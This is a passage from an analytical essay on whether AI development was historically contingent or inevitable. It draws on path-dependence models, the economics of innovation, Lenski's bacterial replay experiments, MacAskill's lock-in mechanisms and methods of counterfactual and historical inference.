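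This answer works best for a very broadly defined outcome, such as "a good way to store and copy writing", and like Bostrom's conjecture it includes no deadline. The colleague also accepts that people can still choose who owns automated machines and who benefits from them. Lichkovski reaches much the same practical conclusion, because he thinks whether automation goes well depends on its details.

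### Technologies that people have steered

In *Technocalvinism*, Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago argues more directly against a fixed order. He agrees that most inventions depend on earlier ones, but he thinks people at a given level of technology can choose what to work on next. People can make bigger shields without first making bigger arrows, and programmers could likewise develop defences against cyberattacks before they develop stronger attacks.

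Drago also answers the claim that inventions quickly follow once they become possible. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, even though the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed them, and that the Incas had llamas but only loaded cargo onto their backs. The cart is a good example of a useful invention that people left unused for centuries, but it is less clear that any early event or choice set them on that path.

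Renewable energy is a better example of steering. Coal and oil had a large lead, and Drago points out that governments and investors paid for renewables long before they could compete on cost, which they now can. Arthur's model shows why such spending can work, and why a little of it may achieve nothing. Suppose each adoption of a technology makes it worth 0.1 more to later adopters, and A has 50 more adoptions than B. That lead is worth 5, so people who would otherwise prefer B by 2 now find A better by 3, and those who already preferred A by 2 find it better by 7. A subsidy of 1 for each person who adopts B would change nobody's choice, but a subsidy of 8 would lead everyone to choose B. After 71 more arrivals, B would be ahead by 21, enough for everyone to keep choosing it without the subsidy.

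People can reverse a technology's very large lead if they spend enough. That doesn't mean a rerun would have turned out differently, because people might deliberately make the same choice in most reruns. Burning coal would warm the planet in every rerun, and most societies that noticed this would have some reason to look for alternatives.

Drago thinks AI itself is a product of unusual choices. Google published the transformer design, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with pledges of a billion dollars from donors who did not expect a return. It later released ChatGPT, even though most people at the company did not expect it to succeed. He concludes that these decisions brought general AI decades closer, and notes that experts now expect it much sooner than they did in 2020.

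Each decision probably did speed things up, but the claim of "decades" needs more evidence than shorter forecasts. Those forecasts show that progress surprised the experts. To estimate how much of that progress would have happened if Google had kept its paper private or OpenAI had never existed, we would need to know what other researchers were about to do.

Drago also accuses Barnett and colleagues of acting as if their own view were wrong, since people who think automation is inevitable have no need to recruit engineers to bring it about. This objection fails because Barnett and colleagues say that people can hasten automation. His point about timing is stronger. Companies have most reason to build AI that assists workers while those workers still have money to spend. If automation takes away enough jobs first, the market for assistive tools may shrink until nobody can afford to develop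 them. That would be path dependence, because the order in which two feasible products arrived would affect which survived.

### Building a lead on purpose

Arthur deliberately left strategy out of his model, in which nobody owns, prices or promotes technology A or B. People do all of these things in real markets, and according to the Santa Fe Institute's account of his work, a company may get ahead "by chance or clever strategy".

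Garud, Kumaraswamy and Karnøe (2010), in *Path Dependence or Path Creation?*, give strategy the central role in how paths form. They were replying to Vergne and Durand, two management scholars who define a path-dependent process as one in which chance events select a path, self-reinforcement keeps people on it, and only an outside shock can move them off it. Garud and colleagues object that this definition makes the people involved passive. In what they call *path creation*, people build the self-reinforcement themselves, for example by offering incentives to early users or forming alliances with makers of compatible products. Sun Microsystems did this in the 1990s to promote its programming language Java. Microsoft at first ignored Java in public, then adopted it to undermine it.

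Events that look like luck may also have been planned. Vergne and Durand cite the good fortune that brought William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, back to Palo Alto in the 1950s, where his company helped to start Silicon Valley. Garud and colleagues reply that Shockley had tried and failed to find suitable investors on the East Coast, and that Frederick Terman of Stanford was determined to build an electronics industry nearby.

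This contradicts Arthur less than it may seem to. He defined "historical small events" as events outside an observer's knowledge, so they can include decisions people made for good reasons. For example, a meeting where a company settles its strategy is a chance event to an outsider who doesn't know about it.

A deliberate push can greatly change the odds. In the market where 60% prefer A and each adoption adds 0.1, B wins about one rerun in 5,000. If a company pays the first 21 arrivals to take B, everyone afterwards chooses B, and B wins every time. Whether B's success is robust then depends on who backed it and why. If the push came from one founder with unusual aims, a small change could have removed both the founder and the result, whereas if several companies had good reasons to back B, it would still win without any one of them. A determined backer can also make an outcome more robust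 than luck would, by trying again after an early failure.

Garud and colleagues also regard lock-in as temporary, since other technologies eventually replaced VHS video recorders. They recommend studying events from the position of the people involved at the time, because any sequence can seem inevitable in hindsight. This is good advice, but it risks exaggerating the influence of those people's plans. Founders who succeeded tend to remember their plans, while those who had similar plans and failed are less likely to be asked about them. Inside accounts can show that people meant to create a path, but finding out how much their efforts mattered also requires cases where equally determined people failed.

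### Proposed turning points in AI

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) work backwards from today's leading AI products, such as ChatGPT, to find the decisions that produced them, asking what made each step possible. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) They then look for points where a small change could have had large effects, and for alternatives that people abandoned. They mark many of their proposals as hypotheses.

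One proposed turning point is OpenAI's early funding, which came from a small group of Silicon Valley investors and institutions. Another came in 2019, when OpenAI created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Fletcher and Khan think this pushed the organisation towards products it could sell and narrowed the range of AI it might have pursued. But they also say the non-profit could not keep its researchers without revenue, and describe the new structure as a logical response. If so, any non-profit that tried to build very large models would have faced the same pressure, which suggests the commercial turn would be fairly likely to happen again if history were rerun. The choice of investor and the terms of the deal could much more easily have been different.

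OpenAI's decision about how to release GPT-3, a language model it announced in 2020, is a stronger candidate. The company kept the model's weights private and offered access only through an application programming interface (API), which let customers send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back. OpenAI said this would let it respond to misuse, whereas it could not take back weights once released. The API also let it charge for access and see how people used the model. Fletcher and Khan suggest that switching became more expensive for schools, companies and programmers as they built around the service. This is the kind of self-reinforcement Arthur described, and OpenAI could have chosen not to start it.

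After OpenAI decided to keep GPT-3 closed, EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, soon set out to reproduce GPT-3's capabilities and publish the data needed to train such models. Closed access thus helped prompt efforts to build open alternatives, which is closer to the balancing urn than to the Polya urn. OpenAI's choice may have had a lasting effect on who earns money from language models but much less effect on whether open ones exist.

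Fletcher and Khan also suggest that the leading companies have become similar because the same small group of specialists moves between them. Such companies would tend to choose similar designs and avoid new methods that perform worse at first. If so, their agreement on a method is weaker evidence that it is the best one than if each company had chosen it independently.

They list publicly owned computing power and smaller, specialised systems among the paths not followed, and think commercial priorities may have pushed these aside. Working backwards from ChatGPT cannot show whether either would have succeeded. It identifies the steps that mattered in actual history, but a step can be essential to one route even when several other routes lead to the same result. Showing that smaller systems lost by accident would require estimating what they could have achieved with comparable money and effort.

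## The view that broad outcomes recur while timing and detail vary

Some people expect a rerun to produce the same major technologies, but at different times and in different forms. The economist Matt Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, imagines a parallel world that diverged from ours shortly after *Homo sapiens* evolved, and asks whether its people would have steam engines, computers and social media by 2022. He concludes that path dependence is "probably quite strong, but not without limits". In his view, people can greatly affect the timing, order and details of inventions, but he suspects that the major kinds of technology appear eventually. His conclusion assumes that people in the rerun keep improving their technology, which he does not consider certain.

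Clancy took up the question to learn how well governments can steer innovation. If he is right, a policy is unlikely to prevent a major technology permanently, but it can greatly affect which technologies people can use in the meantime.

### Why searches for inventions diverge

Clancy's case for strong path dependence begins with small-scale versions of a rerun, which he thinks show at least a noticeable effect. His next argument concerns the number of possible inventions. Most inventions combine existing things, and the number of possible combinations grows extremely fast with the number of things available. His article *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives the example of just 266 ideas, which have about 10<sup>80</sup> possible combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The United States patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 detailed categories.

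The economist Martin Weitzman modelled this kind of search in 1998. Suppose a society starts with 100 ideas and tests all 4,950 possible pairs. If 1% of the pairs work, it gains 49 new ideas. These create 6,076 new pairs to test, which yield about 60 more ideas, and so on. Growth is slow at first, but by the seventh round there are about 153 million untested pairs. If each test costs $1 million, all of America's economic output in 2020 would pay for only 21 million tests, or about one pair in seven.

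As long as a society can test every pair of ideas, the order in which it tests them makes little difference. Once societies have to leave most pairs untested, two that choose different pairs will learn different things. Each successful idea can then be combined with others, so the two societies will also have different pairs to choose from later.

Clancy adds that people explore the possibilities haphazardly. Of the ideas they find, a few get an early lead, often by accident, and then attract a growing share of the attention and money. This is the same kind of reinforcement as in the Polya urn.

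### Why they might still converge

Clancy points out that a huge number of possible inventions may not matter if few of them are any good. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, the quality of new combinations follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. If the best existing technology has a quality of 0, half of all new combinations beat it. If its quality is 1, about one in six do, and if it is 5, fewer than one in three million do. Two societies that both reach a high level might therefore have few designs to choose from.

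But a tiny share of a very large number of designs can still be many designs. Among 153 million combinations, about 44 would have a quality above 5, and different societies could settle on different ones. The argument works only if good designs are few in number as well as a small share of the total.

People also have to find the designs that work. If only one design does a job well, and each of two societies has a 10% chance of finding it, both will have it in only 1% of cases. Clancy's other two arguments give reasons to expect better odds. One is that people can discover the same regularity of nature in many ways. Someone who sees a compass needle move near a live wire and someone who gets a current by moving a magnet through a coil have both found a link between electricity and magnetism. If there are 20 independent ways to make a discovery, and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance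 that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%.

The other is that inventors can look over their options in a way that natural selection cannot. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations of ideas hardly ever entered his mind. If inventors can rule out most bad designs without building them, each society's chance of finding the good one might rise from 10% to, say, 90%, and both would then find it 81% of the time. But in a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, researchers get worse at sorting through combinations as the number grows, and Clancy suspects that the world will eventually become too complicated for people to do it well.

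Some historical evidence also suggests that more than a few designs are workable. In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas collects surprising differences between the technologies of premodern societies, and rejects the replies that the inventions involved were all frivolous or that local materials explain every difference. These cases count against the idea that every problem has a single best solution. They are weaker evidence about a rerun from 1950, because modern researchers read the same journals and can copy one another's successes within months.

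Clancy's view suggests that rerunning AI history from 1950 would probably lead to machines that learn from data, though the date and the leading companies could easily differ. Whether his view predicts neural networks depends on whether we count them as a major kind of technology or as one way to build machines that learn from data.

### Contingency as a matter of degree

In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem proposes that the more sensitive an outcome is to initial conditions, the more contingent and less necessary it is. On this view, most outcomes fall between fully contingent and fully necessary.

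In Arthur's market, for example, when 60% of buyers prefer technology A, its victory is close to necessary if each adoption adds only a little to a technology's value, and much more contingent if each adds ten times as much. The victory has causes in both cases, and Ben-Menahem considers it a merit of her definition that it distinguishes having a cause from being necessary. The definition also lets us say that a person made a difference without first settling whether people have free will.

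An outcome can be sensitive to some conditions and not to others. In *Historical Necessity*, Northcott (2026) concludes that necessity is relative and belongs to our explanations of history rather than to history itself. Someone who says that the First World War was inevitable might mean that it would have happened without the assassination in Sarajevo, and still accept that it would not have happened without the European alliances. Similarly, the emergence of a popular chatbot could be nearly certain regardless of who runs OpenAI, yet very sensitive to the price of chips.

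Beatty also distinguishes two things that Gould meant by contingency. *Unpredictability* means that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and *causal dependence* means that different starting points lead to different outcomes. A marble released inside a bowl shows neither, because it settles at the bottom wherever it starts.

Gould thought that evolution was different, because an animal's ancestry limits what natural selection can do with it. Whales, like fish, have no legs, but they descend from four-legged animals and still have rudimentary pelvises. Beatty also describes a version that combines the two meanings, in which the earlier state was necessary or nearly necessary for the outcome but did not guarantee it.

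People who argue about AI can easily confuse these two meanings, causal dependence and unpredictability, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The claim that ChatGPT would not exist without OpenAI's early donors is about causal dependence, while the claim that the same donors might have ended up funding something quite different is about unpredictability.

### Lizards and bacteria

Gould accepted that nobody can replay the history of life, but he thought nature sometimes provides a fair substitute. Beatty discusses a study in which the biologist Jonathan Losos and colleagues examined *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one of these islands, yet the same four types live on all of them, each suited to a different part of a tree. The lizards on twigs have short legs and large toe pads, move slowly and rely on camouflage.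 Those on trunks and the ground have longer legs and smaller toe pads, and run after their prey. Researchers tested how well each type suits its habitat by timing lizards as they chased them along rods of different widths.

The same types of lizard recur across the islands, but as different species, and Clancy expects a similar pattern for technology. But the lizards are close relatives on similar islands, so they are a better guide to whether several companies with similar staff and equipment would build similar products than to whether rerunning history from a distant date would lead to similar products.

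Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli* come closer to a true replay because they began as clones and have lived in identical conditions. All twelve became better at growing in their flasks, but only one evolved the ability to use citrate. As Beatty points out, neither starting genes nor the environment can explain such a difference. It seems to depend on which mutations happened to arise in each population, and in what order.

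The single success had two possible explanations. The necessary mutation might have been extremely rare but equally likely in every population, so that the others would catch up if the experiment ran long enough. Or earlier chance events might have made this population unusually capable of taking the last step. Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations with the replays from frozen ancestors, which they published in 2008. If the mutation was merely rare, citrate use should have evolved again about as readily from early ancestors as from late ones. It did so only from late ones, which favours the second explanation.

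The experiment therefore showed both of Beatty's kinds of contingency. Identical populations ended up different (unpredictability), and replays from earlier and later ancestors gave different results (causal dependence).

The result challenges the view that only details are contingent. All twelve populations became fitter, but that is a very broad description. The ability to feed on citrate did not recur, and it was an important change because it provided a whole new source of food. In AI too, the outcomes that vary between reruns may include some that people consider very important.

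AI development also looks more repeatable than bacterial evolution because companies constantly copy each other, so a discovery may need to happen only once. Bacteria in one flask cannot acquire a useful trait from those in another. If each of the twelve populations had a one-in-twelve chance of evolving citrate use, the chance that at least one would do so in a repeat of the experiment would be 1 − (11/12)<sup>12</sup>, or about 65%. One success in twelve gives only a rough estimate of the true odds, but the example shows how an event that is unlikely in any single group can be likely to happen somewhere.

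### The objection from coarse description

Technology writer Kevin Kelly says in *Progression of the Inevitable* that showing the course of technology to be inevitable would require "the same abstracted inventions" to arise in roughly the same order if history ran again. One objection is that anything looks inevitable if described abstractly enough.

The objection is logically correct, because a broad outcome is always at least as likely as any narrower one it includes. If 20 chatbot designs each had a 5% chance of winning, the winning design would be highly contingent, but some chatbot would win in every rerun. Someone who looked only at the broad outcome would call the history robust without learning how easily a different design could have won.

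Claims about reruns can still be meaningful. In *If counterfactuals were excluded from historical reasoning* (2016), Ben-Menahem accepts that claims about what would have happened depend on how we describe events, but argues that evidence can confirm or refute them. Once we have chosen a description, the facts determine whether the claim is true.

Fixing the description before looking at the outcome helps only if the description is specific enough to rule out something that could really have happened. It should include a deadline and say what would count as failure. "A machine that converses" fails this test for a rerun from 2012, because one had existed since at least 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that replied to typed sentences by following simple rules. "By 2026, millions of people use a conversational program that learned from examples rather than from hand-written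 rules" could turn out false, so it would be informative if it came true in most reruns.

Lenski's experiment meets the rule fairly well. The citrate was in the broth from the start, and the researchers had thought the bacteria might evolve the ability to use it, so they did not choose this outcome after seeing that it showed a difference.

We already know how AI turned out, so we cannot follow the rule strictly. The best substitute is descriptions that people wrote earlier. In The Technium's *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, Kelly remembers seeing a working picture phone at the 1964 New York World's Fair. Science fiction had featured the idea for a century, and visitors expected to have one at home very soon. Kelly was using one 45 years later. Visitors had the right idea of the technology but were decades off on the date, as Clancy's view would suggest. But one success proves little,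 and a proper test would check every prediction made at the fair, including those that never came true.

### Why a difference of timing can matter

A difference in timing often hardly matters if everyone ends up with the same technology. Few people's lives today would be much different if picture phones had become common five years earlier or later.

Timing matters when a technology's effects depend on what else exists when it arrives. Suppose a dangerous AI capability is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2040, and a defence against it at any time between 2035 and 2045. If the two arrival dates are independent, the defence comes first in one in eight reruns. If the capability's range shifts to 2035 to 2045 as well, the defence comes first in half of them. Both technologies arrive in every rerun, but the five-year delay makes it four times as likely that people will be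 protected from the start.

Timing also affects who holds power. A powerful technology may strengthen one government if it appears in one decade and a different government if it appears 20 years later. Such differences might fade, as most effects of past events seem to have. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that some may soon persist.

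He calls an effect *persistently path-dependent* if it could easily have failed to happen, would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and predictably changes how good that future is likely to be. He also uses a broader definition of lock-in than Arthur's, taken from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who say that a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run form goes from quite uncertain to much less uncertain. On this definition, switching need not be hard, since a ruler might be able to change a policy and still never do so.

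### How differences might become permanent

History so far has been full of upheaval, and almost nothing seems to have had permanent effects. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is also unpredictable while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in one slot. He describes seven mechanisms that might bring upheaval to an end. Four of them would give people more control over the future:

- **Institutions run by AGI.** A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, keep copies of it in many places, and regularly consult the original version to check that later ones had not drifted from its goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the American constitution.
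- **Immortality.** Death has always limited how long any ruler stays in power. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer, he could have filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself.
- **Designed beings.** People may be able to choose the values of the AIs they create, and perhaps those of their children. A dictator would not need to watch over citizens who could never want to rebel.
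- **Self-modification.** People may become able to fix their own beliefs for good. A religious zealot could choose to be unable to doubt.

The other three would remove causes of disruption. Once people have invented nearly everything they can, new technology will no longer upset the existing order. If one country or group dominates the world, it will have no rivals to force it to change. And if defence becomes much easier than attack, those who hold territory can keep it. MacAskill thinks this could happen when people settle space, because whoever is richest or most powerful when star systems become available might hold on to them indefinitely.

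Rulers would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill suggests that a world government secure for ten years might use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". How well it works depends on whether the risk of losing power falls as the terms get longer. If the government had a 90% chance of surviving each term, it would have a 35% chance of completing ten terms, or 10,230 years, but would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk started at 10% and halved with every term, the government would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

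MacAskill says he is not confident that these events will happen. He estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely possible futures differ in how good they are, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. In a summary of the paper, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a probability of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, in which AI drives extremely rapid further progress, will begin within ten years.

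These numbers are his own judgements, and the argument relies on several technologies that nobody has built and on an end to the competition between states that Dafoe thinks has driven technological change. If several powers with different values survive, each may have to keep adapting to the others, regardless of its constitution. MacAskill answers that defence might become permanently dominant, but he accepts that every such period so far has been temporary. Castles and trenches both favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them.

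## What one observed history can show about the others

All three views are claims about how often an outcome would appear across many histories, but we can observe only one. How much we can infer from it about the others depends on what else we assume.

### A single occurrence

Suppose some outcome, such as a popular chatbot by 2026, appears in an unknown share *p* of reruns from 2012. Someone with no idea what *p* is might start with a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After the outcome has occurred once, each possible value of *p* is weighted in proportion to its size, so the probability that *p* lies below some value *x* becomes *x*². The expected share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the middle 95% of the probability runs from √0.025 to √0.975, or about 0.16 to 0.99.

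One occurrence therefore rules out very little. There is still a one-in-four chance that the outcome would appear in fewer than half of reruns.

A different starting belief can lead to a much firmer conclusion. If someone thinks the outcome happens either in every rerun or in one out of ten, and considers these equally likely, then seeing it happen once makes "every rerun" ten times as likely as the alternative. The extra confidence comes entirely from considering only these two possibilities.

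Both calculations also assume that the person chose the outcome before knowing whether it happened. If someone picks an outcome because it happened, the fact that it happened is no evidence about *p*.

### Why a steady trend shows so little

Ten years of steady growth provide ten annual figures, but all ten come from the same history, so we may not learn more from the trend than from a single event about how other histories would go.

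Suppose a Polya urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn. If half the balls are red after 1,000 draws, the long-run share of red will be close to one half, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points (√(0.25/1,003)). Across many new urns, the long-run shares would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, with a standard deviation of about 29 points (1/√12), roughly 18 times as large. An observer who watched only the next few thousand draws from the first urn would see a nearly flat line and might wrongly conclude that all such urns settle at one half.

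We can learn more if someone predicted where the share would settle. In a balancing urn, where each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, the share after 1,000 draws is almost always between 45% and 55%. A Polya urn lands in that range only about 10% of the time. Finding an urn there favours the balancing rule by about ten to one, and finding one at 80% red would all but rule out the balancing rule. Similarly, someone who had worked out from chip prices and company budgets that spending on AI should triple every year would learn much more from seeing it triple than someone who only noticed afterwards that the line on the chart was straight.

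A short record also makes it hard to tell whether the effects of past events will last. Suppose that each year's value of some quantity equals the previous year's value multiplied by *a*, plus a random shock. If *a* is 0.95, about 60% of a shock's effect remains after ten years, but only 0.6% after a hundred. If *a* is 1, the whole effect is permanent. *Conference on Path Dependence*, a report on a 2010 meeting of political scientists, gives processes in which shocks fade as examples of outcome dependence without equilibrium dependence. Twenty years of data would rarely be enough to distinguish 0.95 from 1, and the modern AI industry is not much older than that.

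### Borrowing evidence from other technologies

One way to get more cases is to pool the records of many technologies. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) did this with the costs of 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?*. In the simple version of their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed average amount, μ, plus a random shock with variance σ², and each shock has a permanent effect.

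A forecaster has to estimate μ from the changes over the past *m* years, so a forecast for τ years ahead can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and their variances add up to σ²τ. The estimate of μ will also be slightly wrong, with a variance of σ²/*m*, and the forecaster repeats that mistake for every year of the forecast, which contributes σ²τ²/*m*. Together these give

error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/*m*)

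Suppose a technology's cost has fallen by about 10% a year over 20 years (0.10 in natural logarithms), with yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 0.15. A forecast of the cost in ten years has an error variance of 0.0225 × (10 + 100/20), or about 0.34, so its standard deviation is 0.58. The central forecast is that the cost will fall to 37% of today's. The 95% range runs from 12% to 115% of today's cost, so a rise is unlikely but still possible after two decades of steady decline.

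The same model can be used to roughly estimate how far costs would diverge between reruns. If two histories start from the same cost and share the same underlying rate of progress μ, a one-standard-deviation difference due to new shocks alone would make the cost in one about twice the cost in the other after ten years.

Farmer and Lafond tested their approach by making forecasts from past dates, using only the data available by then, and comparing them with what happened. Once they adjusted for each technology's volatility, the forecast errors had much the same distribution across technologies. This is good evidence that the model estimates the size of forecast errors about right.

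Pooling data across technologies can't show whether a technology would have the same rate μ in another history, because each technology in the data has only one history, and all of them went through the same wars and recessions. People's choices can change the rate, as opposition to nuclear power seems to have done. People are also more likely to keep long cost records for technologies that succeeded, so the data probably leave out the failures, which might have been the most sensitive to chance.

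### Comparing countries and companies

One can also treat different countries or companies as separate histories. If ten companies all adopted the same method, it might seem that almost any company in any rerun would too.

In the 1880s, the anthropologist Edward Tylor used this kind of comparison across several hundred societies. He showed that certain marriage customs tended to occur together and inferred that they were causally connected. Francis Galton asked how many of those societies had developed their customs independently, since neighbours copy one another and related peoples inherit the same traditions. Social scientists still call this *Galton's problem*.

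Copying among companies can remove most of the evidence that their adoptions would otherwise provide. With a uniform prior, ten independent adoptions raise the expected chance of another from 1/2 to 11/12, or about 92%. If nine of the ten companies copied the first, only one adoption was independent, and the chance is 2/3. Partial copying also removes much of the evidence. If the decisions of any two companies have a correlation of 0.5, ten companies provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

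Copying can increase the differences between reruns of history, even as it makes the companies within each rerun more alike. If every company imitates whichever one succeeds first, they will all use the same method, but that method could vary from one rerun to the next. An observer who sees only one history could easily conclude that the method was inevitable. AI companies are especially likely to create this impression because they share papers and staff.

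Researchers can reduce the risk of mistaking copying for independent invention by checking who knew what and when. Copies often include arbitrary details, such as an odd choice of wording or a shared mistake, that independent inventors would be unlikely to repeat. Comparing societies that had no contact avoids the problem altogether, which is why Barnett and colleagues can draw conclusions from the similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish, but no such pair exists for modern AI.

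### Tracing causes within one history

Historians more often study a single case in depth. *Process tracing* is a formal version of this, in which a researcher proposes a chain of events that led to an outcome and looks for the evidence each event would have left. For AI, that evidence might be emails, budgets, early drafts of papers and orders for chips.

These records can show that each event in the chain happened, but showing that one event caused the next is harder because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, discusses a study of the Second Chechen War as an example. The study established that foreign fighters arrived, that schools and training camps followed, and that insurgents then turned to tactics such as suicide bombing. According to Runhardt, a critic of the study, it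 had no evidence about whether the insurgents would have adopted these tactics without the foreigners. She recommends looking at similar wars that no foreign fighters joined. That would help, but wars also influence one another, so Galton's problem arises again.

Wang offers a partial solution that uses only evidence from the case itself. Different causes can produce the same general outcome, but the details often differ. Suppose a company launched a chatbot a few months after ChatGPT. If it was reacting to ChatGPT, we might expect a rushed launch and staff pulled off other projects in December 2022. If it had been planning a chatbot all along, it should have budgets and test schedules from before November. Such schedules would be good evidence that the company would have launched its product in a rerun without ChatGPT.

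Records of past plans are most useful for reconstructing alternative histories over short periods. A company's records from 2022 can show what it intended to do in 2023, but no archive contains the plans people would have made in 2026 if ChatGPT had never existed.

Over longer periods, researchers have to reason about events that never happened. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996) sets out standards for this reasoning. A writer should state exactly what changes and what would result. The change should alter as little of known history as possible and be compatible with everything the argument keeps fixed. Each step should fit well-established theories and statistics, and the reasoning should have implications that researchers can check in other cases.

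Drago's claim that Google brought general AI decades closer by publishing the transformer meets the first standard, since it is clear what changes. But for the design to stay secret for decades, Google would also have needed to stop its researchers from leaving, talking or starting their own companies, so far more of history would have to change than one decision about one paper.

García-Montoya and Mahoney, in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, try to make such judgements more precise. They call an event contingent if it was unexpected given a well-specified set of expectations, and they measure its contingency as the percentage of possible worlds in which it does not happen. They consider an event more necessary for an outcome the more we would have to change our world to get the outcome without the event, and more sufficient the more we would have to change it to get the event without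 the outcome. A *critical event* is contingent, close to being either necessary or sufficient, and at least to some degree both.

Under this definition, the importance of ChatGPT's release depends on the outcome we want to explain. The release was far from necessary for millions of people to use a chatbot by 2026, because in a world very like ours, OpenAI hesitates and a competitor releases one in 2023. But it is hard to think of a nearby world in which OpenAI has the most popular chatbot in 2023 without releasing ChatGPT.

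The percentages are less objective than they look, because nobody can sample possible worlds. Two researchers will arrive at different numbers if one thinks a competitor was nearly ready and the other thinks it would have waited for years, but they will know what evidence to look for. García-Montoya and Mahoney also warn that some surprising outcomes have no critical event behind them. Many small, unremarkable causes can push in the same direction, and a historian who insists on finding a turning point may overlook them.

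### Whether case histories can establish path dependence

In *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence*, Vergne and Durand (2010) recommend that researchers move away from case histories and use simulations, experiments and counterfactual investigation instead. An earlier paper by Vergne, *Chance and necessity revisited*, explains the reasons in more detail.

One reason is that nobody can verify that chance selected a path. In Arthur's model, lock-in begins when one technology happens to get far enough ahead, for example because 20 buyers in a row choose it. A good sales campaign could produce the same run of purchases. Vergne adds a mathematical argument. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin defined a sequence as random if no computer program much shorter than the sequence can generate it. Chaitin showed that it is often impossible to prove that no such program exists,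 so a historian is unlikely to be able to prove that a series of purchases was random.

Critics can also always suggest another explanation, because any two technologies differ in some respect and any difference might be why one of them won. Arthur argued that VHS and Betamax video recorders had similar prices, launch dates and early market shares, and concluded that luck had decided between them. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that VHS tapes recorded for longer. Others could point to the VHS makers' ability to deliver more machines. Five such differences, taken singly or in pairs, give a researcher 15 possible explanations to test against one case.

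Vergne also objects that "the long run" has no fixed date. DVDs replaced video tapes, so in the end it may not have mattered which tape format won. As with steam cars, no one can tell how good the losing format would have become.

The argument about randomness sets too strict a standard. A process can be path-dependent even if buyers don't choose at random, as long as small events unrelated to the quality of the technologies could have changed the winner. A historian can find evidence of this without proving anything about sequences. Vergne's point about competing explanations is much harder to answer, because archival work can't eliminate every difference between two technologies.

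*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) faces this difficulty. It uses case histories to argue that science as a whole is stuck with theories good enough to discourage a search for much better ones. In one case, mathematicians in Cambridge and engineers in Göttingen had rival theories of how wings produce lift, and Mabrok attributes today's standard approach to the wartime success of the countries that used it. But by Mabrok's own account, the British eventually accepted the German theory they had first rejected, partly because it worked, so the outcome looks at least as much like convergence as like an accident of war.

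Simulations avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides which events are random and can rerun them with new random numbers. Vergne simulated an organisation with ten capabilities, each of which gained or lost managers' support depending on its past performance and some random shocks. Three had an early advantage, but it did not determine the result. Two others did little until about period 280, then improved dramatically. After 480 periods no lock-in had occurred, even though success reinforced itself throughout.

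Climate scientists do the same on a far larger scale. They run a model of the atmosphere and oceans many times, with starting conditions that differ by less than anyone could measure, and look for what the runs share. If greenhouse gases keep accumulating, the planet as a whole warms in every run, but a particular region may warm quickly in one decade in some runs and hardly at all in others. The method can separate robust from contingent outcomes because the model is built on known physics and scientists can check it against weather records.

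Nobody has comparable equations for how researchers choose methods or how investors choose companies. In Arthur's market, the winner can be nearly certain or quite unpredictable, depending on how much each adoption adds to a technology's value. Nobody has measured that quantity for AI methods. A simulation of AI history could therefore show which assumptions lead to lock-in, but we would need other evidence to know which are true. Experiments with real people don't need invented equations, and developers can train the same network repeatedly from different random starts, but each of these repeats only a small part of the process.

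### Hindsight and selection

People who judge how history might have gone already know how it went, and this affects their judgement. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) had people read about a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces. He told some of them that one of four possible endings was the real one, then asked how likely each ending had been, given what they had read. People tended to rate an ending as more likely if they had been told it was real, even when it was false.

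Imagining alternatives can cause the opposite mistake. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow (2001) found that specialists who thought through alternative endings to the Cuban Missile Crisis in detail judged those endings more likely. A long book about how AI could have turned out differently might persuade readers for the same reason. Asking someone for the probability of each possible outcome, and checking that the numbers add up to 100%, partly guards against both mistakes.

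A different difficulty arises when an outcome affects who is alive to observe it. Some people argue that engineers should be able to build human-level AI because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) examine this argument in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* Suppose intelligent life evolves either on half of all suitable planets or on one in a billion. In both cases, everyone who wonders how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did.

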